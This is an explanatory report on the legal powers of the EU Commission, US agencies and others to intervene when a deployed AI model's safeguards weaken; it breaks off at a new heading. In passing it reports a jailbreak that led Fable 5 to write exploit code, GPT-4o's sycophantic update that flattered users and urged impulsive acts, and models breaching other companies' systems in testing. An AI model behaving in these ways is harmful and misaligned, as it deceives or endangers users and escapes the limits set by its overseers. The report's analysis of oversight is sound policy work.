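# Whether an independent authority can intervene when a deployed AI system's safety guarantees weaken

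## Safety guarantees, how they weaken and what intervention means

Companies that sell access to AI models promise that the models will refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions, and that the company will watch for misuse. The question is whether an outside authority can step in when such a promise becomes less true after the model goes on sale. Some authorities, including the European Commission, now have that power on paper. But the one prominent shutdown of a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) was the American suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which relied on a law written for exports.

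### What a provider promises

A safety guarantee is a developer's stated assurance, whether or not the law requires it, about how a model will behave or what will protect it. No such assurance is absolute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet against use in cyberattacks. It also said at the launch that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The guarantee was therefore that misuse would be difficult, costly and likely to attract notice, not that it would be impossible. A single successful jailbreak is not enough to show that such a guarantee has weakened, which requires evidence that misuse became easier, cheaper or harder to spot.

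Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the safeguards behind the safety guarantee as layers, none of which is perfect alone. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find the refusals frustrating. In monitoring, staff and software look through past use for patterns of abuse. For this purpose, Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

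Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The same model therefore came with two different safety guarantees. Much of what a provider promises depends on the service around the model, which the provider can change at any time.

The last safeguard is a published safety policy, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what protections it will put in place if it finds them, and who decides. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

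### Five ways a guarantee weakens

When a safety guarantee weakens, the model usually has not changed. Fable 5 was the same model after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. The American government acted on their report three days after the model went on sale. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic classed this as a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour, rather than a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. It then trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work.

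An update can also weaken a system's safety guarantees. The best-documented case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. The new version scored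 well on the standard test sets, and the small sample of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI noticed, judged and repaired its breach of this written promise in under a week, faster than most public bodies could have opened an investigation. But it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. An outsider would have had to infer the change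 from the model's answers.

A safeguard can become inadequate without changing, because people start using the model differently. In its May 2025 account of the same episode, OpenAI concedes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. A safeguard can also become inadequate because models become more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, chiefly to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported the following February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although the tests don't show that the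 risk is high either. The company adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but an outside authority that had to prove its case before acting would have been unable to intervene.

Models that act on their own, running code or using other people's systems, may also go beyond what anyone authorised. By November 2026, models including Claude had breached other companies during testing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because these were tests, what the breaches meant for customers depends on their cause. Anthropic wrote to Congress that misconfiguration explained Claude's hacking incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Fixing the test set-up is enough if it was the whole cause, but if the models were too ready to exceed their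 limits, every deployed copy has the same tendency.

### When the company lowers its own promise

A company can also weaken a guarantee simply by rewriting it. The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

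Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection and delay until it does. The policy does not require a pause in any other situation, though an April 2026 revision states explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

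Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters, and that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that its capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than expected, that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the old policy's strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone and might prove impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund report another justification, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

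In return, the new policy adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, along with Risk Reports every three to six months. It requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version.

Critics accept much of the reasoning for the change but still object to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concedes that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge, but objects that people had relied on the pledge and that Anthropic's employees had told doubters it was binding. Anthropic's defenders can point to a clause, present since the policy's second version, that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Critics reply that the clause covered following a reckless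 rival, whereas the new text lets Anthropic pass the threshold first. The new text partly supports this reading. Anthropic still promises to wait if it has a clear lead, but it makes no such promise for a close race, which is more likely.

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the change in Anthropic's safety commitments, but later came to a more positive one. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they stress that Anthropic lowered none of the protections then in place, only its commitment to stronger ones later. They still worry about self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

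For an outside authority, the procedure for changing Anthropic's policy matters as much as the policy's wording. The chief executive and an internal officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance. Anthropic issued four versions in this way between February and May 2026. The company discloses its changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on what had changed since the previous report, including two revised danger thresholds, but nobody outside the company had to agree to any of these changes.

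Anthropic's conduct has since become stricter than its written promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development but still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. According to Scripps News, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and Amodei also wants regulators to have the power to block releases. Until they do, the company can end the pause whenever it wants.

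### Why a company can cut off its servers but not published weights

A model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Most customers of Anthropic or OpenAI never have the weights. They send requests to servers that the company runs, or that a cloud firm such as Amazon or Google runs under an agreement with it. Every request passes through a point that the provider controls. The provider can add a classifier there, restore an older version of the model, as OpenAI did in 2025, or refuse all requests. Anthropic received the American directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone.

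An open-weight model has no such point, because each downloaded copy runs on somebody else's machine without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies remain, and their holders can run the model without the classifiers or retrain it to refuse less. The same is true of stolen weights, which is why Anthropic's policy treats theft as a separate path to harm.

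### What counts as intervention, and who is independent

Oversight can mean four different activities. An authority may test a model, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with Fable 5's old and new safeguards. An authority may also advise, by publishing its opinion or recommending a repair. It may fine the company for breaking a rule. Or it may change what is available to users, by ordering a new safeguard, a restriction, a suspension or a withdrawal.

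Changing what is available to users is the only measure that immediately protects the people who use the model or are harmed by its use. CAISI can find a serious bypass but has no power to close it. A fine may make the company more careful next year, but the faulty version stays in use in the meantime. The other activities still matter, because an order issued without testing is guesswork, but a country can have a great deal of testing and advice and still have no means of intervention.

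An authority is independent of the company if the company cannot choose its judges, pay for their verdict or control what they see. Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers partly meet this standard. The reviewing organisation must not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, the individual reviewers must not have close personal ties to its staff, and reviewers should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, and they can only comment.

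An authority is independent of the politicians of the day if a president or minister can shape the law but cannot dictate the result in a particular case, or dismiss an official for reaching a result they dislike. The order against Fable 5 was independent of Anthropic but not of politicians, because it came from the executive branch. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration, a phrase that suits a political dispute better than a safety finding. That wording does not show that the motive was political. However, Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and without published reasons outsiders could not tell whether the order rested on a technical judgement or a political dispute.

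## The European Commission's powers over deployed models, step by step

The United States stopped Fable 5 with an export law, whereas the European Union has a procedure written for AI models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents about a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products). The Commission can also test the model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Its AI Office does most of this work, and the powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the legal text, these powers are firmer and faster than they look, even though the strongest is called a "request". However, the fastest has a doubtful legal basis.

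### Which models and which duties

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It therefore covers American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. All these providers must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. Providers of models with systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

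The duty to mitigate risk is the most relevant one when a safeguard weakens, because classifiers and misuse monitoring mitigate risk. But the Act doesn't generally require companies to keep their safety promises. If a company breaks a voluntary promise, the Commission has to show that the change also breached a duty in the Act or created a systemic risk. This is much easier to show when a company weakens a classifier against biological weapons than when its chatbot begins to flatter users.

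The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to GPT-4o, which was already in use in April 2025, but not to Fable 5.

### From a suspicion to a test of the model

The AI Office can monitor providers on its own initiative under Article 89, and a company that builds on a model can send it a complaint about the provider. A scientific panel can also alert the Office to problems. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms.

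Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give facts and reasons, but it doesn't have to prove the danger. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of its members to support an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office can ask for more information until the alert is complete, and then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. At this stage, the provider has no formal right of reply and has not received any request or order.

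The panel's rules exclude experts whose jobs or contracts with AI providers could affect their independence, but they do less to help members who want to investigate. They provide pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. To obtain a provider's confidential documents, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may still refuse the request.

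Without waiting for an alert, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documentation that the Act obliges providers to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. A provider that doesn't answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The current text of Article 101 applies this ceiling to every offence by these providers, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

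The next step is to test the model, which Article 92 allows the AI Office to do after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office can do so if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In the second case, it doesn't have to request documents first.

The Act mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the provider to learn which questions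 the evaluators ask and prepare the model for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests. It must look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but can't choose one. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as refusing information.

### Measures, hearings and fines

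After gathering evidence, the Commission may use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes out of use what the provider has already supplied. Every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Before requesting mitigation, the Commission must also have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

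The article's wording requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better classifier, but the Commission could ask a provider to take the whole model off the market without one. Nor can the Commission avoid the evaluation by treating a weak safeguard as a failure to comply, because the compliance clause covers the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. In practice, a court would probably want technical evidence that withdrawal was necessary, so the lack of an evaluation requirement for withdrawal may help the Commission less than it seems to.

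Article 94 gives providers the protections of *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), part of the EU's general law on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must also give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. A European measure would have to include the details that Anthropic says were missing from the American letter about Fable 5.

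During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the provider can also offer to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct. This may be the most useful outcome when a safeguard has weakened, because the company repairs it and is then bound to keep the repair in place.

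A fine takes longer because the Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the evidence, although normally only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts in full. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The ceiling is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for a larger one. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

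The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it ends. A provider that quietly restores a safeguard can therefore still be fined for the period when the safeguard was weak.

### Whether a "request" binds

A provider that wanted to resist could find some support in the Act's wording. Articles 91 and 92 both state that the provider "shall" supply the information or access requested, but Article 93 has no equivalent sentence and uses "binding" only for commitments that the provider itself has offered. By contrast, the Act says that national authorities "require" a company to act.

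The case that a request under Article 93 is binding is stronger. Under Article 101, failure to comply with a requested measure is grounds for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which makes the request binding in the ordinary sense of the word. Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also says that providers' obligations should be "enforceable" through such requests, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

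However, the Commission cannot itself shut down a model that runs on a company's servers, so it depends on the provider to carry out the request. The Act also doesn't clearly allow a daily penalty that grows until the provider complies. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty" payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it grants only a power to fine. A very large company could keep the model on sale, pay the fine, and fight the case in court. This would be a serious risk, since the Commission could open a second case if the refusal continued, but users would have the weakened model in the meantime.

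### Whether the Commission could act within hours

The AI Office can skip the structured dialogue when it needs to act quickly, because Articles 91, 92 and 93 all say that it "may" start one before it uses its powers. The evaluation is a bigger obstacle to acting quickly, because testing a frontier model properly takes time and the Commission cannot request mitigation without it. The hearing adds ten working days, which the Commission can shorten or drop in an emergency.

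The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a faster route in Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could end in a fine. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie" finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The article requires no prior evaluation and sets no minimum period, so if the Commission already had convincing evidence, it could in principle issue an order the same day.

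The draft already included the interim measures, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported. During the consultation, CCIA Europe, a technology industry trade association, said in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft as a whole needed "significant improvements". The Commission kept the interim measures in the final version.

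The Commission's rules on interim measures may not survive a lawsuit. The Commission wrote them under two provisions of the Act, which let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. Neither provision mentions emergency bans. A provider could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the legislature never granted. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to request withdrawal, and that interim measures only bring this forward. But Article 93 of the Act provides for requests, while Article 5(3) of the Commission's rules provides for orders, so the provider would have a real argument.

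The penalty for disobeying an interim order is also unclear. Article 101 allows fines for providers that ignore a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim orders. The Commission might have to fine the provider for the original infringement instead, or make a separate request under Article 93 and wait for the provider to refuse it.

The infringement requirement also limits when the Commission can order interim measures. If outside researchers discover a new jailbreak, as happened with Fable 5, and the provider has done everything the Act requires, the Commission has no obvious breach on which to base an order, even if the danger is urgent.

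### What the Code of Practice adds after release

The Act states the duties on systemic risk in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how providers can meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Christoph, while Meta is the most prominent company that has not. The Act itself says little about malicious misuse of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Code asks for extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity.

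For a deployed model, the Code mainly helps by giving the AI Office a written record to compare with what the company later does. Signatories commit to keep monitoring their models after release and to update the risk report they have given the AI Office when a change seriously undermines the report's conclusions. Without such a report, the AI Office would first have to find out what the safeguards were supposed to achieve.

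A breach of the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, because signing is voluntary and a provider can meet its duties in other ways. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It also says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and send more requests for information to other providers, as Christoph reports. This rewards companies for signing, but it could lead the AI Office to look less closely at a signatory whose safeguards are weakening.

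### An example: a provider loosens a classifier

Suppose a provider sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and has signed the Code. One of its classifiers blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Customers complain that it also blocks ordinary laboratory questions, so the provider updates it to block fewer requests. The provider leaves the model's weights unchanged and mentions "fewer unnecessary refusals" in the release notes.

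A company that has built a research assistant on the model notices that it now answers questions it used to refuse, and complains to the AI Office. Members of the scientific panel repeat the questions, get the same result and draft an alert, which 31 panel members vote for. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do and must inform the board of member states before acting on the alert.

The Commission then asks the provider for its test results for the old and new settings and any risk assessment it made before the update. If the results show that the new setting lets through more harmless questions and hardly any dangerous ones, the guarantee has barely weakened and the Commission may close the file. If the provider never ran the tests, the Commission has its first evidence of a breach.

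If the answers leave doubts, the AI Office consults the board and evaluates the model with both settings. The provider has a duty to mitigate the risks that come from the model, and it chose to do so with the classifier. It would therefore be a weak defence to argue that the classifier is a separate program and that the model itself has not changed.

If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern and the Commission proposes to request that the provider restore the old setting, the provider has ten working days to respond. Most companies would probably settle at this stage by restoring the classifier and promising to warn the AI Office before changing it again. The Commission could make both commitments binding.

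If the company refused, the Commission would request that it restrict or withdraw the model, and then open proceedings to fine it. One hearing and one written reply together take five weeks, not counting the time needed to test the model, draft decisions or wait for the company to comply. The whole process could easily take several months, and the looser classifier would stay in service throughout unless the Commission used its interim power. The Commission would have a fair case for using that power here, because a provider that loosened a safeguard against biological weapons without assessing the risk has probably infringed the Act.

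### The separate route for high-risk AI systems

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the finished products people use. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as education or the administration of justice. National regulators, known as market surveillance authorities, supervise most of these systems.

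Article 79 gives national authorities a firmer procedure than the Commission has for models. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system, though the evaluation has no deadline. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Such a measure counts as justified across the EU if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months.

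For now, though, these authorities have few rules to enforce. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time. An authority can still act against practices that the Act prohibits outright, but it cannot yet enforce the high-risk requirements against, for example, a system that grades students.

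The same regulation adds a prohibition on AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including ways around its safeguards. To stay on the EU market, such a system must therefore have safeguards that keep working after release. No comparable prohibition covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

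Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the division between models and systems could also delay intervention. If an AI agent starts to exceed its instructions, the cause may lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the product another company has built around it, which a national authority supervises. They also argue that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee systems that act continuously. The Omnibus proposal, as Christoph described it in May 2026, eased the problem of split supervision by giving the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

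### How the Commission approaches enforcement

The AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These are discussions with a provider about how it assesses and mitigates risk. The AI Office had held them for a year before its enforcement powers took effect. It said that they would continue after 2 August 2026 and perhaps intensify, and that it might use formal powers where they proved insufficient.

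It makes sense to start with a dialogue, because companies may explain more in a discussion than in a reply drafted by lawyers, and a small regulator cannot evaluate every model. But a dialogue can continue indefinitely unless the AI Office is willing to end it. The EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission could not compel access then, but it now can for models on the EU market, by setting a deadline and threatening a fine. The Next Web also reported in August that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cyber incidents involving their models.

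The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that it will open cases quickly and finish them slowly. The main duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they still changed the platforms' behaviour because companies saw that the Commission would use its investigative powers. This is somewhat encouraging for the AI Act, but improvement over a year would be too slow for a safeguard that needs repair within a week.

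The AI Office also has too few people for its task. Christoph says the unit for models with systemic risk is small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. American pressure could also make the Commission more cautious. Most of the companies whose models the Commission might want to restrict are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under another law in July 2026.

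## What authorities outside the European Union can do now

The European Commission can demand a provider's documents, test its model, fine it and ask it to withdraw the model. No single body in the United States or Britain can do all four. The government institutes that test frontier models there cannot give orders. Other bodies can give orders or ask a court for them, but they work under laws about consumer fraud, privacy or harmful content. China's internet regulator has all four powers, but it answers to the country's political leaders.

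The table shows the position in December 2026, leaving aside the export controls that the American government used against Fable 5.

| Authority | Demand information? | Test the model? | Fine the company? | Stop or change the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | No | By agreement | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Yes | No, but it can demand test results | Mostly for breaking an earlier order | By settlement or through a court |
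| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | No | Through a court | Through a court |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Incident reports | No | Through a court | No |
| UK AISI | No | By agreement | No | No |
| Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator | Yes, from services the law covers | Partly: it can inspect how a service works | Yes, up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Yes, and a court can block access |
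| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-protection authorities, such as Italy's | Yes | Partly: they can audit the use of personal data | Yes, up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes, by banning the use of personal data |

### Federal testing and the August framework

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, depends on agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the centre's partners, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. The agreements cover models before and after release. Developers often give the centre versions with fewer safeguards or none, which lets it measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed. But the agreements aim for "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no authority to restrict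 a model, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out. CAISI also could not compel a company to give it access.

The centre does have some useful tests. In October, it and Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered most of the questions even when they recognised both uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The government could put the same questions to a model before and after an update to see whether it refuses less often.

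The public might not learn the result. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it still had no permanent director and was receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported. (It had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

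The White House told CAISI to stop publishing while it implemented an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main role to the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. It also has no procedure for a model that is already on sale.

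The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

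A secret voluntary framework can still influence a company. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The government had shut off Fable 5 earlier that month, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. But a company that agrees to such a request has no published standard to argue from, and the public cannot tell whether the government asked for too much or too little.

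### How a broken promise could become a federal case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It doesn't need a special law on AI. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

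If a company advertised that its classifier blocks 99% of a certain kind of attack, then loosened the classifier and left the claim on its website, that would be a fairly ordinary deception case. The Fable 5 jailbreak would make a much weaker case, because Anthropic had not promised complete protection against jailbreaks. It would also be hard to call a policy change deceptive once the company has openly announced it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Customers who had relied on that pledge might still have a complaint about the period before the announcement.

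The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise about it. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, in The News International, notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. It could treat poor protection against misuse of a model in a similar way. Injury would be easier to show when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, because the harmed customer can be identified, than when a safeguard against biological weapons is weak, which creates a small chance of enormous harm to people who may never have used the product.

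Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without requiring it to admit wrongdoing. The order typically lasts 20 years. It can forbid further false claims, require a safety programme and make the company pay for regular outside assessments. It can also stop the use of a product. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC accused it of deploying the technology without reasonable safeguards. A consent order could therefore require an AI company to keep a safeguard at a certain strength, or to have changes tested before release.

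The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an FTC order over that practice. Facebook settled charges about its privacy promises in an order that became final in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken that order. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction when it cannot wait for a settlement, but it would need evidence to persuade a judge at short notice.

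The FTC's AI investigation is still far from that stage. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International, which cites a report by Axios. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says that subpoenas to other organisations will follow.

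The FTC requested marketing material alongside safety records, which suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, though a subpoena is not an accusation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. He also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

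### What the states have enacted

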